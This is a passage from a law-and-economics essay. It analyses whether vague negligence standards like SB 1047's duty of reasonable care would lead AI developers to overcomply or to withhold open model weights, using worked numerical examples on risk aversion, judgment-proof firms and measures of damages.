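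Calfee and Craswell found the same reversal in their 1986 simulations, one of which is repeated in Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017). In that simulation, the efficient level of a harmful activity, such as driving speed, was 500. The simulated people chose 476 when the standard deviation was 10, and 407, which was much too cautious, when it was 100. They chose the efficient level when the standard deviation was 400, and 626, which was too careless, when it was 1,000.

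### How vague is reasonable care?

The critics' second premise therefore holds only if doubt about reasonable care is fairly mild compared with the harm at stake. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error (Proofs)*, an encyclopedia survey of this literature, concluded that under full damages people generally tend to take too much care unless verdicts vary a great deal. He also warned that the analysis has limited practical use, because there is hardly any evidence on how often courts set the wrong level of care.

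Raskolnikov, a tax law professor, expects less uncertainty because lawyers usually know that some conduct will certainly fail even a vague standard and that some will certainly pass. He considers a normal distribution implausible if it is so wide that outright evasion has a real chance of success. With a standard deviation of $16 million, a developer that took no care at all would escape liability 7% of the time, and one that spent double the efficient amount would still be held liable 7% of the time. If the $23 million centre had to be at least three standard deviations above zero, so that a developer that took no care was almost certain to lose, the standard deviation could be no more than $7.7 million. That is just below the point where developers switch from too much care to too little, so this developer would take slightly too much.

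This result depends on the numbers chosen, and courts have no record of judging AI releases, so nobody knows whether $2 million or $20 million would separate a strict jury from a lenient one. A court might also find the decision to publish careless in itself, as the previous section described. No amount of testing would reduce that part of the risk of losing, which adds to the dilution effect.

Because nobody can recall published weights, the same testing leaves more expected harm after an open release than after a hosted one. In the earlier example, $2.5 million of expected harm remained after a month of testing. If the developer could vary its testing continuously, and that month were efficient, it would test too much whenever the standard deviation of the required spending was below about $2 million. If the remaining harm were $50 million, that threshold would be about $40 million. By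 this measure, the critics' premise is more plausible for dangerous open-weight models than for harmless ones. But the gain from withholding dangerous models is also greater, so any extra caution is less likely to deprive the public of a release worth having.

Courts may also demand too much care on average because of hindsight bias. Suppose the bias moves the centre of the distribution from $23 million to $27 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million. The developer's care then rises from $25 million to $27 million. In this example, hindsight bias adds about as much care as vagueness did.

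In the model, a clearer law can also make developers more cautious. If the standard deviation fell from $16 million to $4 million, care would rise from $21 million to $25 million, and only a further large improvement in clarity would bring it back towards $23 million. SB 1047's move to "reasonable care", which Brookings judged both less rigorous and more certain, could therefore have raised or lowered care, because a less rigorous standard normally reduces care in the model but greater certainty can increase it. The developer's expected bill is a better guide to what it would prefer, and in the example that bill falls steadily as the standard deviation drops below $8 million.

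Understanding AI expected lawyers to advise caution, but Raskolnikov describes pressure in the other direction, with clients pushing their lawyers to approve spending less on compliance. Over time, lawyers read a vague standard as increasingly lenient unless the government intervenes, for example by repeating that the standard remains unclear. His examples come mainly from tax and corporate law, where firms repeatedly do similar deals. Lawyers might also relax their advice on releasing model weights if several releases passed without disaster. This is less likely at the first release of an unusually capable model, when they have no earlier cases to reassure them.

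### Correcting the damages

Courts and legislators could try to offset these effects by changing the damages a careless party pays. An old recommendation in the economics of law is to divide damages by the chance of having to pay them. In the example, a developer that takes efficient care has a 50% chance of paying, so this rule would double its damages.

Calfee and Craswell showed that this is wrong for an uncertain standard under full damages, because it corrects the dilution effect and ignores the safety-margin effect. The multiplier that leads the developer to choose x* is

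M* = 1 ÷ [1 − G(x*) + g(x*) × H(x*)]

The right damages multiplier is always less than one divided by the chance that the developer has to pay. When the developer would otherwise take too much care, the multiplier is less than one, so damages should be cut. With a standard deviation of $4 million, the right multiplier is 0.67, and doubling the damages would instead raise care from $25 million to $27 million. With a standard deviation of $16 million, the right multiplier is 1.33, and doubling would raise care from $21 million to $26 million, which is also too much.

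The most important sum is what a developer pays when it only just falls short of the standard, because slightly more care would save it that amount. Calfee and Craswell calculated the ideal sum as G(x*) ÷ g(x*). In the example, this is about $5 million when the standard deviation is $4 million, and about $20 million when the standard deviation is $16 million. Full damages set the sum at $10 million.

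SB 1047's civil penalties would have added up to $10 million to this sum for a first violation with a model trained on $100 million of computing. If the developer expected to pay the maximum whenever a court found it careless, a barely careless developer would pay $20 million in total. That would bring care almost exactly to the efficient level when the standard deviation was $16 million. When it was $4 million, the same penalty would raise care from $25 million to more than $27 million. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites Calfee and Craswell's work for the point that legal uncertainty encourages wasteful overcompliance, especially when penalties are large. The example is consistent with this, but in it a large penalty can also correct too little care.

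Developers take less care when harm might not be traced to them. After an attack with published weights, investigators might never learn which AI model the attacker used. In the economic model, a two-thirds chance of being identified has the same effect as multiplying damages by two-thirds. This would almost exactly cancel the extra care in the example with a standard deviation of $4 million. If the chance were one half, care would fall to $20.5 million. For open-weight developers, poor tracing may therefore offset some or all of the overcompliance that critics expect. SB 1047's requirement to make a model's actions traceable would have reduced this offset where developers could meet the requirement.

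Raskolnikov would multiply damages to make up for the chance that a violation goes undetected, but not for doubt about what the law requires. Calfee and Craswell ask which level of care is best for society, while he asks how likely a party's conduct is to be lawful. Suppose a court multiplied each defendant's damages by one over that defendant's chance of losing. A developer with only a 10% chance of losing would then pay ten times the harm if it lost. On average it would pay for all the harm it caused, however careful it had been, and the difference between lawful and unlawful conduct would disappear. Calfee and Craswell noted that this rule gives parties the right incentives in theory but requires a court to calculate each party's chance of losing. It also gives the worst offenders the smallest multiplier, because they were the most likely to lose.

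### Moving the standard

The alternative is to leave damages unchanged and adjust the standard. If developers would otherwise take too much care, the law can require less than the efficient level, and if they would take too little, it can require more. Calfee and Craswell found that care generally moves in the same direction as the standard, but by less. The one exception is that a stricter standard can reduce care further when people already take too little and the chance of a stricter or more lenient verdict falls very steeply on either side of the most likely one.

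In the example with a standard deviation of $4 million, courts would have to aim at about $20 million of care for the developer to take $23 million. With a standard deviation of $16 million, they would have to aim at about $40 million. The second correction is so large because the developer responds only weakly to the centre of the verdicts when they are widely scattered. A legislature that misjudged how vague its duty was could easily move the standard the wrong way.

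Calfee and Craswell were cautious about how well this would work in practice. Legislatures usually change a standard by changing the words a judge reads to the jury, and very little was known about how such changes affect verdicts. New wording might change how much verdicts vary as well as how strict they are. SB 1047's four factors for judging care had the same limitation, because they listed what courts should consider but included no figure that a legislature could raise or lower.

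### Enforcement that picks out the worst cases

The analysis so far assumes that falling further short of the standard raises the developer's damages only by causing more harm. But prosecutors and regulators often concentrate on the worst violations. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, modelled this by making the chance of enforcement rise with the gap between what a firm did and what the regulator later decides the law required. They asked how vagueness affects the firm's costs, not how it affects the firm's level of care.

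Their main result is that a vaguer standard then always leaves a risk-neutral firm worse off, provided the average requirement stays the same. Suppose a firm's care scores 50 on some scale. If the standard is certain to be 50, the firm has no shortfall. If the standard is equally likely to be 40 or 60, the average shortfall is 5. If it is equally likely to be 30 or 70, the average shortfall is 10, and the firm expects twice as many sanctions. The possible lenient verdicts do not make up for the harsh ones, because the firm gains nothing when its care exceeds the standard by 20 instead of 10. The firm can change its care in response, but this does not fully recover the loss. Sanctions that grow with the size of the shortfall have the same effect. Without either feature, vagueness can raise or lower the firm's costs, as in the last two rows of the table.

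Selective enforcement gives a developer that does not mind risk a reason to prefer clear rules. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Baker and Raskolnikov think selective enforcement can explain such answers without assuming that large companies fear risk. A survey about tax is only indirect evidence about AI, and the companies did not have to pay for the clarity.

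Selective enforcement also weakens the safety-margin effect. If slight shortfalls are rarely sanctioned, a developer close to the line gains little by taking extra care. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General might have sought injunctions only against the clearest breaches. After a catastrophe, though, the Attorney General would probably not have overlooked even a narrow shortfall. Calfee and Craswell's model fits enforcement after a catastrophe better.

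Schwartz notes that developers have a further reason to take care where private claimants can sue. A claimant will not normally bring a case that costs more than it is likely to recover, so a developer that takes enough care to weaken the case against it may avoid being sued. This matters less when the claimant is a state responding to mass casualties, because a lawsuit would cost little compared with the harm.

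Baker and Raskolnikov also found that vagueness can help a firm that must get approval before it acts, if a cautious regulator is more likely to approve a plan the further it exceeds the required standard. The firm benefits when the standard turns out to be very low, because approval becomes more likely. It loses nothing extra when the standard turns out to be extremely high, because the regulator would have refused anyway. A developer that needs a licence to publish its weights could therefore prefer a vaguer standard than a developer that can publish first and defend itself later.

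### What uncertainty can do for the law

Calfee and Craswell assumed that everyone faced the same costs of care, but AI developers' costs differ. A company with experienced safety testers can check a model more cheaply than one hiring its first testers, and a court may not know how large the difference is. The reasonable-person standard largely ignores such differences. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that this single standard works better when it is somewhat vague.

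In the paper's main example, the expected harm is 1 ÷ x, where x is the amount of care taken. Each unit of care costs c, which differs from person to person and averages 1. The efficient level of care is 1 ÷ √c, so people with lower costs should take more care. A court that knows only the average cost requires 1 unit from everyone. If everyone knows the standard, someone with a cost of 0.25 takes 1 unit, although 2 would be efficient, because the second unit would not reduce their liability. Someone with a cost of 2.25 also takes 1 unit, although about 0.67 would be efficient, because anyone who takes less than 1 is liable for all the harm. Only people with costs above 4, fewer than 5% of people in the example, fall below the standard. They take the care that is efficient for them and pay for any accidents.

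Uncertainty breaks up this cluster in two ways. The first is smoothing. If nobody knows exactly where the line is, a person with low costs of care gains by taking more than the expected standard, because each extra unit still improves the odds of escaping liability. A person with high costs finds the extra safety too expensive and takes less. Care then falls steadily as its cost rises, as it should. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call the second mechanism projection. People who don't know what is reasonable for the average person guess partly from their own situation, so someone whose costs are low assumes that others' costs are low too and expects a high standard.

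Smoothing lowers the total cost of care and accidents only when uncertainty is moderate. In the example, a little uncertainty raises the cost because most people take too much care. With more uncertainty, the cost falls almost to the lowest possible level. With a great deal, everyone takes too little care and the cost rises above what it was with no uncertainty. When projection also operates, the cost can keep falling at levels of uncertainty where smoothing alone would no longer reduce it.

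For AI developers, projection would probably be weaker than smoothing. Under SB 1047, a company could have read its competitors' published safety protocols instead of guessing from its own costs. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also warn that experience may correct people's mistaken beliefs about the law, and that people may persuade themselves that whatever suits them is legal. A developer that wanted to publish its weights might convince itself that light testing was normal. Smoothing does not depend on mistaken beliefs, so it could still help when developers' costs differ and a court cannot measure them.

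Their analysis leaves out the possible harm of vagueness that matters most to critics of SB 1047, which is the loss when a developer decides not to publish its weights at all. The model cannot measure this loss because the people in it differ in how carefully they act, but all of them go ahead.

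## Why some developers would withhold weights and others would not

A developer can test a model for longer, but it must then either publish the weights or keep them, leaving aside staged releases and other partial forms of openness. Treating release as a yes-or-no choice makes it possible to test the critics' third premise, that the extra care a nervous developer can take is to withhold the weights, and their fourth, that some of the lost releases would have done more good than harm.

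Suppose a developer has taken and paid for efficient care and is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. V is the total benefit of publishing, to the developer and everyone else. C is the part of V that the developer captures, for example by selling related services. H is the expected harm that remains despite that care. All three include only what publishing adds beyond hosted access, because a developer that keeps its weights can still sell access to the model. Publishing is worthwhile for society if V is greater than H.

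If a disaster happens, a court may find the developer careless. Let q be the chance of that verdict, which would be a mistake here because the developer took efficient care. If the developer then pays full damages and nothing more, its expected liability is q × H. A risk-neutral developer publishes if

C > q × H

### When vagueness alone stops nothing

If a risk-neutral developer captures the whole benefit of a release, C equals V. Because q is at most 1, q × H cannot exceed H. The developer therefore publishes whenever V is greater than H, even if a court would blame it after every disaster. Uncertainty about the verdict never stops such a developer from making a worthwhile release.

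However, uncertainty can lead a developer to release a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. If q is one half, the developer will release a model with $15 million of benefits and $20 million of expected harm, because it expects to pay only $10 million.

In *Do Excessive Legal Standards Discourage Desirable Activity?* (2007), the economist Steven Shavell similarly argued that overly strict standards cannot wrongly curtail an activity when the law enforces them through negligence, because a party can choose to be negligent instead of complying. Suppose courts demanded $60 million of safety work for a release worth $50 million, when $2 million of work would be efficient and would leave $20 million of expected harm. A developer that complied would lose $10 million. If it instead spent $2 million and accepted that it would lose in court after any disaster, it would pay $20 million in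 damages on average and come out $28 million ahead.

Shavell's conclusion does not apply to regulation that requires a party to meet the standard. A developer that must do the $60 million of safety work before publishing will withhold the weights. SB 1047 included both liability and this kind of regulation. Under its damages provisions, a developer could publish and pay. Its ban on releases with unreasonable risk did not allow this, and the Attorney General could enforce it by injunction. A mistaken reading of the ban could therefore have stopped a worthwhile release by any developer.

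Where the law relies on damages, vagueness alone is not enough to support the critics' argument. Any one of four other factors could complete it: benefits of release that go to other people, penalties larger than the harm, legal costs that even a careful developer has to pay, or developers' aversion to risk.

### Benefits that go to other people

Suppose publishing a model would bring the public $50 million of benefits, of which the developer captures $4 million, and would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. The expected harm is $20 million, so publishing would leave society $30 million better off on average.

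If the developer sees a 10% chance that a court would wrongly find it careless after a disaster, its expected liability is $2 million. That is less than the $4 million it captures, so it publishes the weights. If the chance is 30%, the expected liability is $6 million, so the developer withholds the weights and society loses the $30 million. The decision changes at 20%, where the expected liability equals the developer's $4 million.

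With a clear negligence rule and a reliable court, the same developer would pay nothing after a disaster because it took reasonable care, so it would publish for any captured benefit above zero. Under strict liability, which makes a party pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, the developer would expect to pay the full $20 million and would withhold. A vague duty of care falls between these two rules. Each percentage point of probability that a court finds the developer liable despite its care adds $200,000 to its expected liability, while the developer receives none of the $46 million in benefits to other people.

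Economists usually consider it a defect of negligence that people who take due care do not pay for the losses they still cause. As Shavell (1986) noted in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, they may therefore engage in a risky activity when they should not. The defect is useful when a developer captures little of the benefit of releasing weights, because the developer's disregard for harm to strangers offsets its disregard for the benefits they receive.

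The two defects do not cancel exactly. A risk-neutral developer publishes when H is less than C ÷ q, and society wants it to publish when H is less than V. These conditions match when

q = C ÷ V

A developer that captures 8% of the benefits, as this one does, makes the right choice if it expects to pay for 8% of the harm. If it expects to pay for none, it publishes even when the expected harm far exceeds the $50 million of benefits. At a 10% chance of liability, it withholds models with more than $40 million of expected harm, so the only worthwhile releases lost are those with expected harm between $40 million and $50 million. At 30%, it withholds models with more than about $13 million of expected harm, and the loss is much larger.

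The fourth premise therefore depends on what share of the benefits developers capture and what share of the harm they expect to pay for. Nobody has measured either share for open-weight models. The critics' case is strongest when developers capture a tiny share of the benefits, because a small doubt about the verdict is then enough to stop a good release. Competition among companies that host the same open model suggests that this share is often low. A company that publishes a model to draw programmers to its other products may capture more. A non-profit laboratory may capture almost nothing in money. But if it counts benefits to the public as its own, it behaves like the developer that captures everything, and vagueness alone will not stop it from releasing a good model.

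The calculation also assumes that a court is equally likely to blame the developer regardless of how dangerous the model is. If courts find against the developers of dangerous models more often, liability falls more heavily on the releases that society wants to stop. SB 1047's four factors left unclear how much weight a court would give to a release's benefits to the public, and this uncertainty matters most to developers that capture little of the benefit themselves.

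The third premise also depends on what precautions cost. Facing a 30% chance of liability, the developer in the example could take more precautions instead of withholding the weights. If another $1 million of testing and record-keeping would cut the chance to 10%, publishing would cost the developer a total of $3 million, and it would publish. Society would lose at most $1 million to overcompliance instead of $30 million to overdeterrence. If the same reduction cost $3 million, publishing would cost $5 million and the developer would withhold. The critics are right about weights only if precautions that reassure a lawyer are expensive compared with what the developer earns from release, or if the lawyer mainly worries that a court will treat publishing itself as careless.

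### Penalties and legal costs

A careless party may have to pay more than compensation. If a court doubled the damages, the developer's expected liability at a 10% chance of error would rise from $2 million to $4 million, which equals the benefit it captures from release. It would withhold the weights at any higher multiple. A developer that captured the whole $50 million benefit would publish until damages reached 25 times the harm. Penalties therefore discourage beneficial releases most when the developer captures little of the benefit.

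A fixed penalty matters much less when it applies only after a disaster. With a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, the careful developer in the example would pay a $10 million penalty under SB 1047 once in 10,000 releases, an expected cost of $1,000 per release.

Legal fees for defending a lawsuit after a $20 billion disaster might reach $500 million, but at a 1 in 1,000 chance they add only $500,000 to the expected cost of publishing. Frequent small claims could add more. If a release has an even chance of bringing a lawsuit over some minor misuse, and a successful defence costs $5 million, the expected cost of that defence is $2.5 million. Adding the $2 million of expected liability brings the total to $4.5 million, which is enough for the developer to withhold the weights. Most such small claims would have come under ordinary tort law with or without SB 1047.

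### When courts make mistakes

A second body of theory starts from mistaken verdicts instead of the legal standard. *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1989) is among the works that treat compliance as a choice between obeying the law and breaking it. As Schwartz explains, courts sometimes hold an innocent party liable, which makes obeying the law less attractive, and sometimes clear a guilty one, which makes breaking it more attractive. Both mistakes reduce compliance.

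Overcompliance is possible in Calfee and Craswell's model but not in this one. Schwartz attributes the difference to the choices available, since a party that can only comply or violate cannot take a little extra care to improve its chances in court.

Neither version includes the option of staying out of the activity. The following invented example gives a developer that option. Suppose that a safety test costs $4 million, that publishing brings the developer $6 million, and that an inspector reviews every release and fines developers $10 million for skipping the test. The inspector is wrong equally often about tested and untested releases, so if it fines 10% of the tested ones, it also clears 10% of the untested ones.

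| Rate of mistakes | Profit from testing and publishing | Profit from publishing untested | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4 | Tests and publishes |
| 10% | 1 | −3 | Tests and publishes |
| 30% | −1 | −1 | Withholds |
| 45% | −2.5 | 0.5 | Publishes untested |

The profits are in millions of dollars. Between error rates of 20% and 40%, the developer withholds, as the critics predict. Above 40%, it skips the test and publishes, because the inspector's decision is almost random and testing gives hardly any protection. So making a legal standard vaguer can first stop careful releases and then bring back careless ones.

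Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, studied the loss of harmless acts directly. Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, modelled people with an opportunity to do something harmful and people with an opportunity to do something harmless. Authorities examine a fraction of all acts, and a court sometimes punishes the harmless ones by mistake. Someone with a harmless opportunity takes it only if the private benefit exceeds

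chance of examination × chance of a mistaken finding × size of the sanction

In the open-weight example, the chance of a disaster, and so of a trial, is 1 in 1,000. A trial has a 10% chance of ending in a mistaken verdict with damages of $20 billion, so the expected damages from a mistaken verdict are $2 million, as before.

Kaplow then asked how strong the evidence should be before a court imposes a sanction. Accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also chills more harmless ones. The best standard of proof satisfies

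f_H × (h − b_H) = γ × p′ × f_B × b_B

The left side is the gain from deterring slightly more harmful acts. f_H measures how many people are on the verge of committing one, h is the harm each would do, and b_H is the benefit each would give up. The right side is the loss from chilling harmless acts. γ is the number of harmless opportunities for each harmful one, p′ is how fast mistaken findings rise as correct findings rise, f_B measures how many people are on the verge of giving up a harmless act, and b_B is the benefit each loses. Avoided harm offsets the lost benefit only when the sanction stops a harmful act.

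US civil courts ordinarily impose liability when a claim is more likely true than not. Kaplow's comparison shows that this rule does not depend on the size of the harm and matches the best standard only by chance. Under his analysis, the size of a possible catastrophe from open weights favours accepting weaker evidence against a developer, while the number of benign releases for each dangerous one favours demanding stronger evidence.

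His formula also leaves out benefits to other people, which matter a great deal here. Suppose a weaker standard of proof stops one dangerous release, with a net harm of $100 million, and deters two harmless ones. If society loses only the developers' own benefits of $4 million each, the weaker standard costs $8 million and is clearly worthwhile. If each harmless release would have brought $50 million in total benefits, including those to other people, the loss is $100 million and the weaker standard only breaks even.

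Two of Kaplow's further results complicate the critics' case. When a harmful event triggers the investigation, as a catastrophe would, stronger deterrence can reduce chilling, because fewer harmful events mean fewer investigations in which a court might blame an innocent party. Demanding stronger evidence can also raise the chance that someone is sanctioned for a harmless act, since more people then commit such acts and come before the courts. Making every case harder to prove may therefore not protect benign developers.

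Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, extended the analysis and gave examples of chilling from several areas of law, including doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice claims. Doctors resemble open-weight developers in one respect, since most of the benefit of their work goes to others. But Kaplow's basic model assumes that the chilled act does no harm, and a release that society should welcome can still carry substantial risk. In the example with $20 million of expected harm, withholding the release costs society $30 million rather than $50 million, because the harm is also avoided.

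### A developer that fears large losses

A risk-neutral developer treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 billion as a cost of $2 million. A risk-averse developer would pay more than $2 million to be rid of it. Economists often describe this attitude with constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the amount a party would pay to avoid a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. If T is the party's risk tolerance, a loss of L with probability p is as bad as a certain cost of

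T × ln[1 + p × (e^(L/T) − 1)]

Suppose the developer's risk tolerance is $5 billion, which means it would pay about $100 million to avoid a coin toss for $1 billion. For the release, L ÷ T is 4, and e^4 is about 55. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying, the formula gives a cost of about $27 million, more than 13 times the expected loss. The developer captures only $4 million from the release, so it withholds. It would withhold whenever the chance of a wrong verdict was above about 1.5%, while the risk-neutral developer would withhold only above 20%.

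Risk aversion can also prevent a release even if the developer would capture all the benefit, which vagueness alone could not do. At a 30% chance of a wrong verdict, the risk-averse developer treats that threat as a cost of about $80 million and gives up a release worth $50 million to it. The critics' argument therefore holds even without uncaptured benefits, but with them it holds at a much lower chance of a wrong verdict.

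Insurance could remove much of this effect. An insurer that expected to pay out once in 10,000 such releases could cover the developer for $2 million plus costs and profit, and the developer would publish as long as the premium was below $4 million. Nobody would need the policy under a perfectly clear negligence rule, since careful parties would never owe damages. In his 1986 paper, Shavell noted that uncertainty about the verdict could create demand for liability insurance among risk-averse parties.

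Insurers may not want to sell developers liability insurance for releasing model weights. Shavell's *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* argues that insurance against changes in the law is largely unavailable, mainly because such a change causes losses to many parties at once. The paper is about legal change, not vague standards, but its reasoning partly carries over. All other developers with similar practices would learn from the first verdict on a release of model weights that they, too, might be careless. For an insurer with ten such clients, one judgment could raise the expected claims on all ten policies. A disaster itself would usually involve one model, which is easier to insure, although $20 billion is a lot of cover for one client.

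### Whether large companies are risk-averse

The example gave the cautious developer a risk tolerance of $5 billion. At a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, the developer withholds the weights if its tolerance is below about $16 billion and publishes them if it is higher. A company with a tolerance of $16 billion would pay about $31 million to avoid the $1 billion coin toss. A company with a tolerance of $200 billion would pay only $2.5 million, and would treat the threat of liability as a cost of $2.1 million, almost the same as a risk-neutral company would. Whether risk aversion matters for the largest technology companies therefore depends on whether they behave more like a company with a tolerance of $16 billion or one with a tolerance of $200 billion.

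There is a standard reason to expect managers to be more cautious about releasing weights than their shareholders would like. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so a large loss at one barely affects their wealth, and they want its managers to maximise average profit. Managers cannot spread their careers in the same way. An executive who approves a release that ends in mass casualties may never work in the industry again, while one who keeps the weights private will rarely be criticised for it. A company's general counsel has a similar reason for caution. But share options pay executives for gains without charging them for losses, which can make them bolder than their shareholders.

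Reputation can make a risk-neutral company look risk-averse. If a verdict of carelessness would cost the company $30 billion in lost business on top of the damages, a 10% chance of error adds $3 million to the expected loss. That raises the total to $5 million, and the company withholds the weights. But customers may leave because of the disaster itself, whatever the court decides. The expected loss of business is then $30 million, and the company would withhold the weights under any legal standard, however clear. A more precise law can reduce only the reputational loss that a verdict causes.

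Companies say they dislike legal uncertainty. In the Grant Thornton survey on tax guidance, three-quarters were willing to pay higher taxes for clearer guidance, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why*. A settled dislike of risk would not normally change so much in a year, so the answers probably also reflected events in international tax policy.

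The main reason to expect the largest companies to be risk-averse is what their individual managers stand to lose. Risk aversion is more plausible in a mid-sized company, which has enough assets for a court to take but too few to survive losing them.

### A developer that cannot pay

A developer with assets of $100 million, by contrast, can pay only half a percent of the damages from a $20 billion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a wrong verdict is 10%, its expected payment is 1 in 10,000 of $100 million, or $10,000, so it publishes the weights. It would also publish if the total benefit of release were only $10 million and the expected harm were still $20 million, as long as it captured $4 million of the benefit. Even if a court were certain to find it careless, its expected payment would be $100,000.

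Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. According to Shavell (2005), such parties engage in harmful activities too often, whereas parties with enough assets engage in them only if their benefits exceed the expected harm. In Shavell's 1986 example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear power plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, only because the utility cannot lose more than it owns.

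Limited assets also cancel the effect of risk aversion, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. A developer with $100 million and a risk tolerance of only $50 million, one hundredth that of the cautious developer above, would still treat the threat of liability as a cost of about $32,000.

A judgment-proof developer also has less reason to take care before it publishes, although negligence reduces this problem. Suppose a $2 million precaution lowers the chance of the $20 billion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, which saves $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, a developer takes the precaution only if it has more than $2 billion to lose, because the precaution reduces its chance of losing everything by 1 in 1,000. Under a clear negligence rule, the precaution removes the 2 in 1,000 chance of paying, so $1 billion in assets is enough. Shavell described this stronger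 incentive as an advantage of negligence.

Vagueness removes most of the advantage. If a court wrongly blames a careful developer 30% of the time and wrongly clears a careless one equally often, the developer needs about $1.8 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost, nearly as much as under strict liability. In this range, a vaguer duty leads developers of moderate size to take less care without changing their willingness to publish.

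A shortage of assets can also distort which precautions a developer takes. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* (2006) showed that insolvent parties may favour precautions that make an accident less likely over those that make it smaller, and may even take too much of the first kind. A developer with $100 million pays the same after a $10 billion disaster as after a $20 billion one, so halving the size of the disaster saves it nothing, whereas halving the chance of the disaster halves its expected payment.

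Insurance will not fill this gap unless the law requires it. A policy covering the full $20 billion would cost at least $2 million, and 99.5% of the premium would pay for losses that the developer could not have paid anyway. Shavell showed that it is rational for parties with few enough assets to go uninsured. If they did buy full cover, they would be more selective about risky activities because they would pay for the expected harm through the premium. But if the insurer could not observe their precautions, insurance would weaken their incentive to take them. Insurers can probably check more easily whether a laboratory ran a test than whether it ran the test well.

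### Which developers go on publishing

The table compares the three developers, with costs in millions of dollars. Each captures $4 million from a release with $20 million of expected harm.

| Developer | Cost of the legal threat at a 10% chance of error | Cost at a 30% chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral and able to pay | 2 | 6 | Publishes at 10%, withholds at 30% |
| Risk-averse and able to pay | 27 | 80 | Withholds at both |
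| Assets of $100 million | 0.01 | 0.03 | Publishes at both |

None of these decisions depends on the total benefit of the release. If that benefit is $50 million, the risk-averse developer's caution costs society $30 million. If it is $10 million, the same caution saves society $10 million. In that case, the risk-neutral developer that publishes when the chance of error is 10% does net harm.

Vague liability therefore changes who publishes weights as well as how much is published. Risk-averse developers with assets to lose are the ones that withhold, and they are also the most likely to have paid for careful testing. Those that still publish include the developers least able to afford compensation. Suppose a cautious company would have published a model with $50 million of benefits and $20 million of expected harm, and a poorer rival publishes a similar model without the $2 million precaution,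 which raises expected harm to $40 million. If the cautious company withholds its model and users turn to the rival's, benefits would exceed expected harm by $10 million instead of $30 million, and a victim of the disaster would be much less likely to receive compensation.

The cost of training limits this effect for the most capable models, since a company with $100 million could not have afforded to train a model above SB 1047's cost threshold. But whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm as well as the company's assets. A company with $2 billion could pay only a tenth of the damages from a $20 billion disaster, so its expected payment in the example would be $200,000. A foreign developer with few assets that an American court can reach is in much the same position, whatever its total wealth.

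Clearer wording would lead some developers that now withhold their weights to release them. It would hardly affect judgment-proof developers, which have too little money to pay damages and so expect to pay close to nothing under any standard of care. An injunction could still stop them from releasing, because a court can order a poor company to keep its weights private as easily as a rich one, provided the court has jurisdiction over the company and issues the order before publication.

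## Which harms the releaser would have to pay for

The prediction that an unclear standard can make developers too careful depends on full damages, meaning that a careless developer pays for all the harm that followed. If the developer pays only for the harm that permitted conduct would have avoided, an unclear standard does not make it too careful, provided it is risk-neutral and receives the whole benefit of its release. Which measure of damages applies is a question of causation.

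### Full and incremental damages

Kahan, in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989), illustrated the difference with a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose the fence should be 10 feet high but the owner builds it 9 feet high. A 10-foot fence would have stopped a ball that crosses at 9½ feet, but not one that crosses at 15 feet. Under full damages, the owner pays for the injuries both balls cause, while under incremental damages, the owner pays only for the injury from the lower ball.

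The choice between full and incremental damages matters most to someone who falls just short of the standard. If a fence is an inch too low, full damages make the owner pay for every ball that goes over it, while incremental damages cover only the balls that a high enough fence would have stopped. This difference creates the safety-margin effect, which Grady, in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (1983), called the "sword of Damocles" effect.

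Calfee and Craswell proved that incremental damages remove it. As before, x is what the developer spends on care, H(x) is the expected harm that remains, and G(x) is the chance that a court accepts x as enough. Let z be the care that the court turns out to require. If z is greater than x, the developer pays H(x) − H(z), the harm that the missing care would have prevented. Its expected cost is

x + ∫ [H(x) − H(z)] g(z) dz

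where the integral covers every z above x.

Suppose a developer already spends the efficient amount, x*, and considers spending one more dollar, which would prevent a dollar of harm. Because of the dilution effect, this would save the developer only 1 − G(x*) dollars on average. The safety-margin effect disappears, because a developer that only just falls short of the standard owes almost nothing. If there is any chance that a court would accept x*, the developer would save less than a dollar and so spends less than x*.

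In the earlier example, efficient care cost $23 million. If the care that courts require has a standard deviation of $4 million, the developer would spend about $25 million under full damages and about $20 million under incremental damages. If the standard deviation is $16 million, the developer would spend about $21 million and $18 million, respectively.

Under incremental damages, courts that always demand too much care do not cause excess care. Schwartz sets out Kahan's reasoning. If the efficient height for a fence is 10 feet and every court wrongly demands 11, an owner who builds to 10 feet pays only for injuries from balls that cross between 10 and 11 feet. Those injuries cost less than the eleventh foot of fence, so the owner builds to 10 feet and pays for the injuries. Hindsight bias in courts would therefore not make such an owner overcautious.

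### Three degrees of openness

A developer may have more choices than publishing weights or keeping them. Suppose it can host the model, give the weights to vetted users such as universities, or publish them for anyone. Wider access brings larger benefits, all of which the developer receives. The chance of a $10 billion disaster is 6 in 10,000 if it hosts the model, 8 in 10,000 if it gives the weights to vetted users, and 10 in 10,000 if it publishes them. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

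| Access | Benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm | Chance of a finding of carelessness | Developer's gain, full damages | Developer's gain, incremental damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 20 | 6 | 14 | 10% | 19.4 | 19.4 |
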